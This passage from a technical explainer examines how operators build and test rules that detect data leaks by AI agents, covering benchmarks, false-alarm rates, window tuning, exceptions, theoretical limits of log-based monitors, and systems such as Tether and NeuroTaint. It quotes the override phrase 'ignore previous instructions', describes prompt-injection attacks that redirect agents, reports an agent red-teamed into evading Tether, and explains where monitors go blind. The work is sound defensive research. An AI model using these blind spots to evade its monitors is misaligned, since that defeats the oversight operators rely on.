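| Revised, in a working SIEM | AdvBench | 15 of 50 |
| Revised, in a working SIEM | HarmBench, a second collection of harmful requests | 7 of 50 |
| Revised, in a working SIEM | Harmless prompts | 2 of 26 |

The original rules failed on AdvBench because they matched phrases that people use to talk a model out of its safety training, and AdvBench prompts are plain requests for harmful things. Maiorano then added terms such as "identity theft" and "phishing", and patterns that pair a verb like "create" with a harmful object. Because that failure prompted the changes, the later AdvBench figures are no longer a clean test. The HarmBench figure is probably a better guide to how the rules perform on unseen prompts.

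Recall halved in the working SIEM because its search software was stricter about capital letters and did not accept one of the symbols in the rules. The same symbol stopped all eight web-shop rules from matching anything. These rules raised no false alarms on 50 harmless requests, so the fault could be missed without also testing them on an attack.

None of the templates describes a sequence. Each test attack is a single request, and Maiorano leaves rules about several requests to later work. Automating those rules may be harder. In CTI-REALM, a benchmark for AI agents that write detection rules, Microsoft found that performance fell from 0.585 on Linux tasks to 0.282 on cloud tasks, and attributed the drop to the difficulty of correlating several data sources. An exfiltration rule that links a file read logged by the operating system to a request logged by the proxy needs that kind of correlation.

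The results of simulated attacks also vary from run to run, because the chatbot's language model doesn't always give the same answer. In five runs against the chatbot, 8, 8, 8, 10 and 8 attacks succeeded. An operator who regenerated the rules daily would get a slightly different set each time. Maiorano suggests accepting a rule only if its attack succeeds in some minimum number of repeated runs.

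### Rules that pass their own tests

A rule's own tests can reveal little, as Agent Threat Rules, an open collection of more than 400 rules for detecting attacks on AI agents, shows. The project's documentation, *agent-threat-rules*, requires each rule to include examples that it should match and examples that it should not. An experimental rule needs at least one of each, and a stable rule needs five. One rule looks for the phrase "ignore previous instructions". The attack in its sample test contains that exact phrase, and the harmless example asks the agent to ignore a typo in a previous message.

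In May 2026 the project also tested the whole collection on outside sets of attack prompts. Two of these come from garak, NVIDIA's tool for probing language models. The narrower one contains real-world *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to make a model drop its safety rules.

| Set of attack prompts | Samples | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks found in use | 650 | 98.0% |
| garak, all types of attack | 3,475 | 38.5% |
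| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% |

Adam Lin, who maintains the collection, says in Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* that every rule used in the evaluations with the lowest recall had passed its own tests. The rules match particular wordings, and the project describes PromptBench and PromptInject as sets of paraphrased attacks. An operator who saw only the project's advertised figure of 98.0% would know little about what the rules miss.

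These sets contain prompts rather than sequences of commands, so they don't show how many leaks a read-then-send rule would catch. The lesson for pattern matching in general is that tests written by a rule's author cover only the cases that author thought of. A rule about credential files can pass a test that uses `.env` and still miss every kind of credential file that isn't on its list.

The project also recorded 1.3% recall on AdvBench. It considers this expected because AdvBench is meant to test whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether a filter recognises manipulation attempts. If that is right, Maiorano's revision changed what the rules were meant to detect as much as it improved them.

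The documentation lists a false-positive rate of 0.0% for all four sets in the table, but only by convention, because the sets contain no harmless prompts. A scan of 96,096 published agent skills is more informative. The rules flagged 1.35% of them, and at least 57.7% of the flagged skills were malware. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the rules missed.

### The silent run

In a silent run, a rule records its matches without alerting anyone or blocking anything. *Evaluation Results*, from the CloneGuard project, reports an unusually large test of this kind. The developers of CloneGuard, a monitor for coding agents, replayed sequence rules on 208,127 recorded sessions in which agents worked on reported problems in software projects. The figures are self-reported.

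| Rule | Harmless sessions flagged | Setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive file read, then a web request through the agent's fetch tool | 5 (0.0024%) | Enforced |
| Sensitive file read, then a shell command that contacts an outside address | 0 | Enforced |
| Write to the agent's own configuration | 1 (0.0005%) | Enforced |
| Write to a file that affects the build, then a build command | 32,887 (15.80%) | Advisory |

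According to CloneGuard's *Evaluation Methodology*, the developers inspected the five matches in the first row and found ordinary test scripts that read a configuration file and then made a web request.

These rates are far below the 29.3% that Kekatos and colleagues' general rules produced. If, as before, 10 of every 100,000 sessions contain an attack, a false-positive rate of 0.0024% would mean two or three false alarms. If the rule also caught 7 of the 10 attacks, about three-quarters of its alarms would be real. But CloneGuard reports no recall for its sequence rules, and a rule that rarely fires will produce few false alarms whether or not it catches attacks.

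The sessions were also an easy test for the rules, because an agent fixing a bug in a public project seldom needs a password or an outside server, while an agent that deploys software may need both many times a day. According to CloneGuard, its false-positive rates have been checked only on coding sessions, and operators should treat rules for browser and financial agents as experimental. The false-positive rate can depend heavily on the test samples. CloneGuard's separate checks on text wrongly flagged 22.2% of harmless samples in the project's main test, but 43% of those from an independent source.

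An operator therefore needs to run the rule silently on many of the company's own sessions. If a rule's true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance that it raises no alarms in *n* independent harmless sessions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the rule raises no alarms in 1,000 harmless sessions, its false-positive rate is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean 300 false alarms in 100,000 sessions. To show that the rate is probably below 0.007%, the level at which about half of the alarms would be real in the earlier example, the rule would have to raise no alarms in roughly 43,000 harmless sessions.

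### Setting the window and threshold

The silent run also gives the operator data for choosing the window, which is how far back from a send the rule looks for a sensitive read. Superagent's commercial monitor allows sequences of two to eight steps and a window measured in time or events, according to its manual, *Creating rules*. The manual's example rule matches a read of `.env` followed by a sign of outbound traffic within 30 events. An agent can generate that many events quickly. Sysdig recorded a coding agent that took 10 seconds to complete five rounds of asking its model what to do and running a tool, a pace at which 30 tool calls take one minute.

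This example uses an invented set of traces from 5 attacks and 20 harmless sessions. For each session, the operator counts the tool calls from every sensitive read to the next request to an unapproved server, and records the smallest count.

- **Attacks:** 1, 4, 12 and 45 calls. In the fifth attack, the agent had read the file in an earlier session, so there is no gap to measure.
- **Harmless sessions:** 2, 9, 18, 27, 38 and 60 calls. The other 14 sessions contain no such pair.

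The rule fires if the gap is no longer than the window:

| Window | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 calls | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 20 calls | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| 50 calls | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Whole session | 4 of 5 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Widening the window can never reduce detections or false alarms, because a session that matches a rule within a short window also matches it within any longer one. Going from 50 calls to the whole session isn't worthwhile, because it adds a false alarm and catches nothing new.

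Even going from 20 calls to 50 looks worse at realistic attack rates. The change raises recall by 20 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 10. If 10 of 100,000 sessions are attacks, it catches 2 more attacks and produces about 10,000 more false alarms.

Raising a threshold usually lowers both recall and false alarms. One of the advisory rules in CloneGuard's *Detection Engine* fires when an agent calls the same outside tool more than five times within its last ten events. Raising the five-call limit makes the rule fire less often, while widening the ten-event window makes it fire more often. The right threshold also depends on what the operator wants to protect. A rule about customer databases might reasonably ignore small uploads, but the same threshold could miss a stolen access key, which is only a few dozen characters long.

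### Exceptions

Suppose the operator of the invented set chooses the 50-call window and looks into its five false alarms. Three were login tests against the company's payment service, and two began with a settings file that contains no secrets. None of the attacks involved either one. The same approved coding agent ran all 25 sessions, and the attacks came from instructions planted in its reading. The possible exceptions then have these effects:

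| Exception | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 5 | 5 of 20 |
| Requests to the payment service | 4 of 5 | 2 of 20 |
| Reads of the settings file | 4 of 5 | 3 of 20 |
| Both of these | 4 of 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Everything the approved agent does | 0 of 5 | 0 of 20 |

Exempting the agent is the simplest change, but it makes the rule useless because the exemption still applies when the agent is manipulated. Exceptions for a destination or a file are safer but can still allow leaks. In the *Tether* example, the inventory leaked to GitHub, an approved destination, so an exception for a service with many users should name a particular account or project if the monitor can see it. A settings file may be harmless when it is exempted, but somebody could later add a password to it. The operator should also test the exceptions on new sessions, because exceptions written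 to fit five known false alarms will remove those five even if they work badly on other sessions.

The security company Elastic gives similar advice, based on the July 2026 intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face. It distinguishes noisy "mechanics", the routine steps by which programs get things done, from outcomes that matter whoever causes them. It advises operators to tune alarms for mechanics by process ancestry (the chain of programs that started a process) and by the machine's role. For example, they might silence an alarm about repeated package installations started by the build system on a build server, but keep it on an accountant's laptop.

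Elastic advises keeping four outcomes active even when an approved agent is the parent process:

- a data-processing or web service starts a shell, a download tool or a decoder
- a process collects credentials
- someone uses those credentials, for instance to log in from an unusual place
- a newly created program or an AI agent's process contacts an unusual destination

An attacker's code can run inside a trusted program. Its commands then appear in the log under a legitimate service's name, and an exception for that service would hide them. In a separate case that Elastic reviewed, a session of the coding agent Cursor tried to extract decrypted login tokens from a Mac's password store, and security software blocked it. A blanket exception for Cursor could have hidden the attempt.

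Elastic sells the detection rules it recommends, but its argument doesn't depend on whose rules are used. It also says that sequences help but are easier to evade than lasting signs of a single outcome, which is a problem for a monitor based on command sequences. An attacker can break a match by getting just one step past the monitor. Relying on single outcomes also has a drawback, since credential access alone accounted for most of the blocking-rule hits from agents in Sophos's data.

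### From logging to blocking

Once the silent run looks acceptable, the operator can turn on alerts. Reviewers then decide whether each alert was justified, and their decisions give a direct estimate of the rule's precision, which logging alone does not provide.

Some tools offer responses short of blocking. Prempti, which checks coding agents' tool calls against rules, can allow a call, deny it and tell the agent why, or ask the user, according to CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026). CloneGuard reports matches by default, but operators can set each rule to run the call in a restrictive sandbox or block it. Asking the user is the weakest of these options if the questions come often, since Claude Code's users approve almost all permission requests.

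Superagent starts only four of its built-in rules in blocking mode. They cover deleting everything on a machine or in a user's home folder, destructive disk operations, programs that copy themselves until the machine stalls, and killing every accessible process. Hardly any legitimate task calls for these, and each is visible in a single action. The other built-in rules start by only recording matches, to avoid blocking legitimate work. Severity is a separate setting. The manual's read-then-send example rule has the highest severity but doesn't block anything, which makes sense because a real leak would be serious but the rule can't confirm one.

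### Retesting when agents change

A rule can stop working well even if nobody edits it, because the agent's model, skills or tools may change. The false-positive rate of the five general rules varied about twofold between the models in AgentDojo, so switching models could double a company's false alarms. A new skill can change the commands an agent runs, and a renamed tool can drop out of the categories that the rules rely on. Sophos had to adjust its old rule about PowerShell formatting because agents kept triggering it.

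Rules and exceptions that depend on an agent's identity need particular attention. Sysdig found that coding agents are installed in such different ways that it had to work out how to recognise each one separately. If an update changes how an agent is installed, exceptions for that agent and rules that watch only that agent may stop applying. The operator will notice a failed exception because it causes alarms, but a failed rule raises none.

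The basic safeguard is to keep recordings of attacks and harmless sessions and replay both after every change to the rules, the agents or the monitor. Old recordings can't show how a new model behaves, so the operator also has to add fresh sessions. Superagent checks that a rule compiles before saving it, and each machine checks again before using a new set of rules, keeping the old set if the check fails. This catches errors in a rule's code, but Maiorano's web-shop rules were also valid and still matched nothing on the working system. To find such a failure, the operator has to run a harmless version of the attack on the live system, such as reading a dummy key and sending it to a server the company owns, and see whether the alarm arrives.

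## What can no rule over a command log decide?

Operators can repair many of the failures described so far by adding a missing credential file to a rule's list, correcting a faulty keyword, or writing a clause for one more copy. Other failures would remain even if every rule were well written, either because the log lacks the necessary information or because no program can work out the answer. The main results about these limits predate AI agents and apply to monitors of any kind of program.

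### Predicting what a script will do

A hook that checks a tool call before it runs has the text of the command and perhaps of a script that the command starts. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, implies that no method can always determine correctly from that text whether the command will send a secret to an outsider.

Rice's theorem is about semantic properties, which are facts about what a program does rather than how its text is written. "Sends the password file to an outside server" is a semantic property, while "contains the word `curl`" is a fact about the text and is easy to check. If some programs have a semantic property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

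To see why this holds for leaks, suppose someone had built a perfect leak checker. Take any program M that uses no files and no network, and put it in a two-line script:

```
run M
send the password file to an outside server
```

The second line runs only if M finishes, so the script leaks the file exactly when M finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

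Many scripts are still easy to judge. For example, a command that copies one named file to another leaves little doubt about its effect. The theorem only rules out a checker that is right about every script. It also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A checker for a real machine could in principle go through every possible state, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

A more common difficulty is that the text leaves out something the monitor needs. Take this ordinary line from a script:

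```
curl --data @"$REPORT" "$SERVER"
```

If a logged command uses variables such as `$REPORT` and `$SERVER`, whose values are set elsewhere, the command itself doesn't identify the file or the destination. A script's behavior can also depend on the date or a server's reply. Such a script may behave differently tomorrow, so harmless earlier runs aren't enough reason for an operator to exempt it.

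People who write program analysis tools have long had to work around these limits. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) explain in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate. A Wellesley College lecture, *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007), gives two practical responses: restricting the system and making conservative approximations.

Strands Box restricts the system by giving the agent a built-in shell. Sistla and colleagues say they couldn't test Box on their coding tasks partly because it doesn't support arbitrary Linux programs or general Python scripts. A conservative checker instead takes any script as input but returns "safe" only when it can prove that the script is safe. Otherwise it returns "unknown", and the operator has to decide whether to let the script run.

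A monitor can also avoid the prediction problem by letting the command run and recording what it does. It then has to check only one run, which is much easier than checking every run the script could produce. But watching one run isn't enough to enforce some policies.

### What a monitor can enforce from one run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

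- Each run passes or fails by itself, without comparison with other runs.
- Once a run has failed, nothing that happens later can make it acceptable.
- Every run that fails does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind *safety properties*. Informally, they state that some bad thing never happens.

A read-then-send rule passes this test. Schneider's first example is a two-state machine that forbids sending a message after reading a file, essentially the machine with the states Clear and Exposed. Basin (2012) notes that history-based access rules in general are enforceable.

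Other reasonable policies fail the test. Suppose a company requires the user to approve every export but allows the approval to come afterwards. When the agent requests to export a file, the monitor can't determine whether the user will approve it later. It has to either block some exports that the user would have approved or allow some that the user never approves.

The `After` rule about deleting temporary copies fails too, since the agent could always delete them later. Schneider discusses a similar case, in which a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop.

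A deadline helps only if the monitor can keep it from arriving by halting the agent. If the agent has 20 steps to delete the copies, the monitor can halt it before the twentieth, so the agent never breaks the rule, although the copies are still there. A one-hour deadline doesn't help, because the hour will pass even if the monitor halts the agent. A monitor that can act as well as block can enforce some policies outside Schneider's class. For instance, it could delete the leftover copies when the session ends.

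A program that reads the log after the session has an easier task, because by then the log shows whether the approval came or whether the agent deleted the copies. But the log records only what happened, which is not enough to identify some leaks.

### Two programs with the same log

Suppose a company keeps a file called `decision.txt`, which contains one word, "yes" or "no", depending on whether the company will bid for a rival. Two programs read the file and then post a word to a public page:

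```
Program A                        Program B
word = read("decision.txt")      word = read("decision.txt")
post("yes")                      post(word)
```

Program A makes a routine check that the file is readable, and then posts "yes" to report that the company's website is working. It posts the same word whatever the file contains. Program B posts the decision. Their logs are:

| File contains | Log of program A | Log of program B |
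|---|---|---|
| "yes" | Read `decision.txt`, post "yes" | Read `decision.txt`, post "yes" |
| "no" | Read `decision.txt`, post "yes" | Read `decision.txt`, post "no" |

If the file contains "yes", the two programs produce identical logs, even though the logs include the full text of the post. A rule that uses only the log has to allow both programs or block both, yet only program B leaks the decision. The programs would have posted different text if the file had contained "no", but the log can't show this because that run never took place.

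A monitor with the text of these two programs could easily tell them apart, but Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, distinguish two kinds of requirement. A *trace property* can be checked one run at a time, and their first example is a ban on writing to the network after reading a file. A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on the whole set of runs that a system could produce. One of their examples, called observational determinism, can be put like this:

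> For any two possible runs *t* and *t′*, if they look the same to an outsider at the start, they look the same to the outsider throughout.

The outsider can't see the file, so at the start they can't tell a run where it contains "yes" from a run where it contains "no". Program A meets the requirement because it posts the same word in both runs. Program B doesn't, but neither of its runs shows the leak alone, so proving the leak takes both. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) also includes information flow among the requirements that individual runs aren't enough to judge.

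Clarkson and Schneider found that every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property. They do not claim that this is always true, because researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of an information-flow policy.

Comparing runs is sometimes practical. Clarkson and Schneider proved that if two runs are always enough to reveal a violation, checking the requirement is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on two copies of the system running side by side. An operator could run a short script in two sandboxes, each with a different dummy secret, and compare what it tries to send.

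The comparison is much less informative for a whole agent. A language model may word a message differently each time for reasons unrelated to the secret, so a difference doesn't prove a leak. Matching messages don't prove that the agent is safe either, because a third secret might have produced a different message.

The example depends on the secret being one common word. A 40-character access key is very unlikely to appear in an outgoing request by coincidence, so if a rule finds the key there, that is good evidence that the secret is leaving the machine. The problem is more serious for facts that are short or easy to reword, such as a decision, a price or a diagnosis.

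Blocking any post that matches the file's contents stops program B but makes program A leak. Program A always posts "yes", so the filter blocks its post when the decision is "yes" and lets it through when the decision is "no". An outsider who knows how program A and the filter work can learn the decision by checking whether the post appears.

Preventing some of a system's possible runs can never break a safety property, but it can break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing the first two choices makes the system always output the secret.

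### Why a monitor has to overestimate

When a harmless program and a leaking one produce the same log, a monitor that checks only the log has to either flag both, which raises a false alarm, or allow both, which misses the leak.

According to Schneider, a monitor meant to prevent information flow actually enforces a stricter policy that also forbids some harmless runs. For example, "no external send after a sensitive read" stops an agent that has read a sensitive file from sending its contents, but also from sending a harmless status message. The strictest policy would forbid every run, which would prevent all leaks but make the agent useless.

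Sistla and colleagues' system also errs on the side of blocking. In their tests, 17 of its 74 false alarms came from commands that opened secret files without necessarily using the contents, such as a search through every file on the machine. The researchers consider this a fundamental limitation of system-call monitoring.

Better rules can still reduce the overestimate, as the rules that tracked individual copies of the inventory did. But that improvement depended on the log showing which file went into which, and no rule can distinguish between two identical logs.

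### Where leaks get missed in practice

Rules also miss attacks for more ordinary reasons, probably more often than in cases like programs A and B. A better rule fixes some of these misses completely, while others need a better log or a different kind of monitor.

| Reason for the miss | Would a better rule help? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has written a rule for the pattern | Yes, once someone has thought of it |
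| The data leaves through a permitted destination | Partly, if the permission can be narrower |
| The log doesn't include the action | Only by blocking the unrecorded channel altogether |
| The harm is in the meaning of a text | Only by flagging harmless texts as well |

**Unwritten patterns.** The five general rules missed the calendar changes in STAC because none covered that type of action. Kekatos and colleagues also describe an R-Judge record in which an agent gives a dog walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. None of the general rules fired. The researchers then wrote a rule requiring consent before a permanent grant, which fired on this record but not on a version with prior consent. Such a gap is easy to close once someone has seen an example, but each new rule closes only one gap.

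A rule can also fail because its terms are defined too narrowly. Schneider points out that a ban on sending after reading works only if the definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message, and some of these may be obscure. An operator can instead list the permitted actions and refuse everything else. The monitor then blocks unfamiliar harmful actions, but it also blocks any harmless action that nobody thought to list.

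**Permitted destinations.** An agent may need to post to a customer's project page or a supplier's support desk. If it posts the wrong record there, the log contains only event types that the operator approved. The operator can narrow the permission, but a customer's right to see a particular record may depend on a contract or a phone call. A rule can use that information only if someone has entered it in the system. The log also can't show what the recipient does with the data afterwards.

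A rule can't match an event that the monitor never received, such as the work of a database server or of a background process that outlives the command. To see how much this matters, Sistla and colleagues examined recorded agent sessions that they could replay but had left out of their main test. A policy that banned all background processes and database connections would have intercepted 36.3% of these sessions in *MonitoringBenchHonest*, which covers system administration, and 71.5% in *LinuxArena*, which covers software engineering.

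The policy reacts to the use of a channel regardless of what passes through it, so those figures are not detection rates. It would also interrupt an agent making an ordinary database query. The researchers suggest that the monitor could prompt the user in such cases. Tracing the whole container in which the agent runs, or translating database queries into typed events, would supply some of the missing information about what passed through the channel.

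Even when the log records an action, a rule that checks the history will fail if it relies on log content that an outsider can write, as the planted payee lines showed.

No rule over a command log can decide whether the meaning of a message gives away confidential information. Suppose an agent reads a confidential decision about a takeover and then emails a supplier, "It might be wise to hold off on the new contract until spring." The email contains no text from the file, but the supplier might still guess the decision. A sequence rule can flag the email because it followed a confidential read, but it would also flag every other outside email sent after that read.

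Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the *MonitoringBenchHonest* sessions they had left out, and 22.1% of those from *LinuxArena*, could be judged only by inspecting content. They conclude that no formal monitor could handle these sessions. Their example of a purely semantic attack is a malicious change to code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. The log would show an edit to a permitted file, just as it would for an honest repair.

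Kekatos and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by sorting policies according to what they depend on:

- the current action alone
- data from earlier in the session, such as a known payee
- the time since an earlier event
- the meaning of free text

A formal monitor can apply the first three kinds if the log has the necessary fields. It can't judge the meaning of free text, which takes a person or a language model. In about 29% of the STAC cases, the harm depends on that meaning. A rule can still catch some of these cases by flagging the action that delivers the text, such as sending an email.

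### What a conservative rule can still do

These results rule out exact detection, but an operator can often manage without it. As Schneider points out, a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one. The operator can keep the takeover decision from leaking by forbidding a larger set of messages that includes every one the decision could have influenced, without knowing whether it influenced a particular message.

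Programmers accept the same trade-off from compilers, which turn source code into a form a computer can run. Many compilers reject code unless they can establish that it is free of certain errors, so they reject some correct programs, and programmers rewrite them. Whether an agent can adapt as easily depends on whether it has another acceptable way to finish the task.

A crude rule can be safer than a precise one. The filter that compared each post with the file made program A leak, because whether it blocked a post depended on the secret. The two-state machine blocks the post from both programs whatever the file contains, so an outsider learns nothing about the file from the missing post. The drawback is that program A's harmless message about the website doesn't get through. The protection works only if the monitor recognises every way to read the file and every way to send data out.

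How much a strict rule disrupts an agent depends on the agent's work. A ban on sending data after a sensitive read would hardly affect an agent that summarises payroll records, but it would stop most of the work of an agent that deploys software.

Operators can sometimes reduce the drawback by dividing the work between two agents. One reads the confidential files without network access, and the other has network access but can't open the files. But if the second agent needs the first one's results, someone still has to decide what may pass between them.

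## What do data tracking, trained classifiers and decoys add?

A rule that blocks every outside message after a sensitive read stops a lot of harmless work, because it checks the order of events without tracking the data. Several newer methods use other evidence. Some monitors track data from file to file, and some classifiers learn from examples of attacks. Operators can also plant fake credentials that nobody has a reason to use, or have a language model review the whole session.

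### Labels that travel with the data

Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built, keeps a sensitivity label on every file. It handles each command in five steps:

1. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the disposable layer.
2. Tether records the program's system calls. If the program tries to contact a server, a local proxy holds the request.
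3. Tether translates the system calls into 11 types of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
4. It checks each action against the policy and updates the labels after each action that the policy allows.
5. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether has to forward or drop a held request while the command is still running, since the program may be waiting for a reply. It checks the actions so far before doing either. Tether can still discard a file change when the command ends, but it can't recall a forwarded request.

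The labels for confidentiality run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. When a program combines data with different labels, the result gets the highest of them. The agent's context, meaning the text the model has in front of it as it works, also has a label. If L(*f*) is the label of file *f* and C is the label of the context, the main updates are:

| Action | Update |
|---|---|
| The agent reads *f* | C becomes max(C, L(*f*)) |
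| The agent writes its own text to *f* | L(*f*) becomes max(L(*f*), C) |
| A program copies *s* to *d* | L(*d*) becomes L(*s*) |
| A program combines *s* and *t* in *d* | L(*d*) becomes max(L(*s*), L(*t*)) |
| A program uploads *f* | No change |

The full rules for copying and combining also raise the new label if the destination folder has a higher one. An upload changes no labels, but Tether checks them before allowing it. In its simplest form, the rule is:

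```
allow upload(f, host) only if L(f) is Public
```

This one rule covers any number of copies. Suppose a program copies file *f*₀ to *f*₁, then *f*₁ to *f*₂, and so on up to *f*ₙ. Each copy passes on the label, so:

> L(*f*ₙ) = L(*f*ₙ₋₁) = … = L(*f*₀)

The rule checks only the label of the last file, so the number of copies does not matter. Tether therefore denies the upload of the inventory even after it has passed through a temporary file, but allows the upload of a status report copied from a public template. Copying over a file also replaces its old label, so a report that held the inventory becomes Public again if the agent overwrites it with a public template.

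The method becomes much less precise once sensitive text enters the agent's context. Tether can't determine which parts of the context influenced the model's next message, so it treats all of them as possible influences. The policy used in the tests therefore checks max(C, L(*f*)) before an upload. After the agent reads the inventory, C is Sensitive and no update rule can lower it, so the policy blocks every later upload to an ordinary outside server, as the two-state machine does in its Exposed state.

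In the inventory example, the agent could therefore post its harmless reports only before reading the inventory. Older systems of this kind often include an action that lowers a label when someone judges that doing so is safe. Sistla and colleagues left this action out because their tests didn't need it, and say it would be easy to add. Someone would then have to decide when to lower a label.

A policy with labels can be hard to check by hand. The one used in the tests has 24 rules and long lists of exceptions. Sistla and colleagues wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved seven properties of it. One is that no series of allowed actions, however long, sends Secret data off the local network. A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them. However, the proofs are about abstract actions, so if Tether fails to detect that a program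 read a file, they guarantee nothing about that file's contents.

### Tether's results

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which agents work on ordinary tasks, some of which are paired with a harmful side task. For comparison, they ran Claude Code's automated check on the same sessions with Claude Sonnet 5 as the language model, both with its default instructions and with Tether's policy added.

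| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Claude Code check | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Claude Code check with policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Claude Code check | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
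| | Claude Code check with policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

The language model could not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line didn't show what the scripts did. It also sometimes gave different verdicts on the same session. Tether avoids the first problem by running the script and recording what it does.

The 100% applies only to sessions in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. This restriction favours Tether because it excludes attacks that can be recognised only by reading the text. Even so, on LinuxArena the language model with the policy missed only two attacks and flagged about a third as many harmless sessions as Tether.

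Sistla and colleagues excluded sessions they couldn't replay from start to finish and those that needed outside services they couldn't imitate. They also excluded the sessions described earlier that depended on the meaning of a text or used background processes or databases. They give only percentages for these groups, not counts, so readers can't calculate what share of all attacks Tether would have stopped.

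Another reason for caution is that the false-positive rates come from a policy adjusted to these benchmarks. A language model drafted the policy, and the researchers tested it on benchmark sessions and revised it until it stopped blocking too much harmless work. A new workplace would probably see more false alarms at first. The researchers did set each task's labels and approved servers from the description of the ordinary task, without using information about the side tasks. The attacks on MonitoringBenchHonest cover only four side tasks, so they are less varied than 199 sessions might suggest.

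Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected system files that the task hadn't asked for, often while the agent was installing software. Another 7 came from contacting servers that the task description didn't mention, and the other 17 came from commands that opened secret files. The researchers argue that Tether was right to react to the edits and the server contacts, and suggest that it could ask the user instead of refusing. Asking would be less disruptive, but it would interrupt users just as often. If 10 of every 100,000 sessions contain an attack, as assumed earlier, an overall false-positive rate of 4.7% means about 4,700 false alarms for every 10 attacks.

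The researchers also tested Tether against an agent trying to get past it, which the replays could not do. They gave Gemini 3.8 Flash ten tasks with a harmful goal, five of which involved stealing a file, and allowed up to 15 rounds for each. Over three versions of Tether, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 40% to 0% as the researchers fixed the gaps the agent had found. A second language model threw out any action that Tether wasn't designed to trace, so this result has the same limited scope as the replays.

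Sistla and colleagues give no figure for the time Tether adds to a command. They say only that strace has significant overhead and slowed their experiments, and that a faster tracing tool could replace it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that methods for tracking information flow in agents are often too slow for agents that have to respond quickly.

Writing the policy also takes work. Sistla and colleagues mention that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

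### Following data through the model

Other researchers have tried to track data after it enters the model's context. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tool that searches the log of a finished session for links between a source and a sink. Its sources are mainly tools that return text an attacker could have written, but operators can add others.

In one example, an agent rewords a confidential patient note and puts it into a research memo, so a search for the original wording finds nothing. FIDES, an existing system that attaches labels to tools and their results, flags the memo because the agent wrote it after fetching a web page that contained planted instructions. But FIDES would also flag an ordinary memo based on a harmless web page. NeuroTaint instead compares numerical representations of the meaning of the source and the memo.

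In another example, a planted instruction makes the agent send its results to an attacker's address. The outgoing data doesn't contain the instruction, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the connection. NeuroTaint replaces the suspicious source with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have made the call. This is similar to running a script with two different secrets and comparing the results. NeuroTaint also keeps its labels when an agent stores information in one session and uses it days later, which a rule limited to one session would miss.

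Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint and FIDES on 400 scenarios they built. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows from source to sink, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The gap would probably be smaller on other tests, because they designed the scenarios around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for. NeuroTaint also needs the model's written reasoning as well as its tool calls, and it adds about a quarter of a second to each unit of work it checks. It can explain a leak but not prevent it, because it works on finished sessions.

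A label on a whole file can also be too coarse. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a payment date and amount to an auditor. The agent reads the transaction record and sends the credit card number and security code as well. The file and the recipient are both correct, so a rule about either could only block the whole email or let it through.

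Lin and colleagues track individual fields instead. They count a field as over-shared if the agent took it from the source and sent it out, but the user didn't ask for it and the receiving tool doesn't need it. Several language models vote on which fields are necessary, with privacy laws as a guide.

The researchers used this method to test agents before release. In an environment based on 6,675 real tools, 57% of the possible chains of tool calls shared too much data, and about 65% of the data fields sent were unnecessary. The researchers wrote prompts to trigger these chains, so the 57% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary sessions would leak data. Still, an agent can expose private data even when there is no attacker and it contacts only approved addresses.

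### A classifier trained on tool calls

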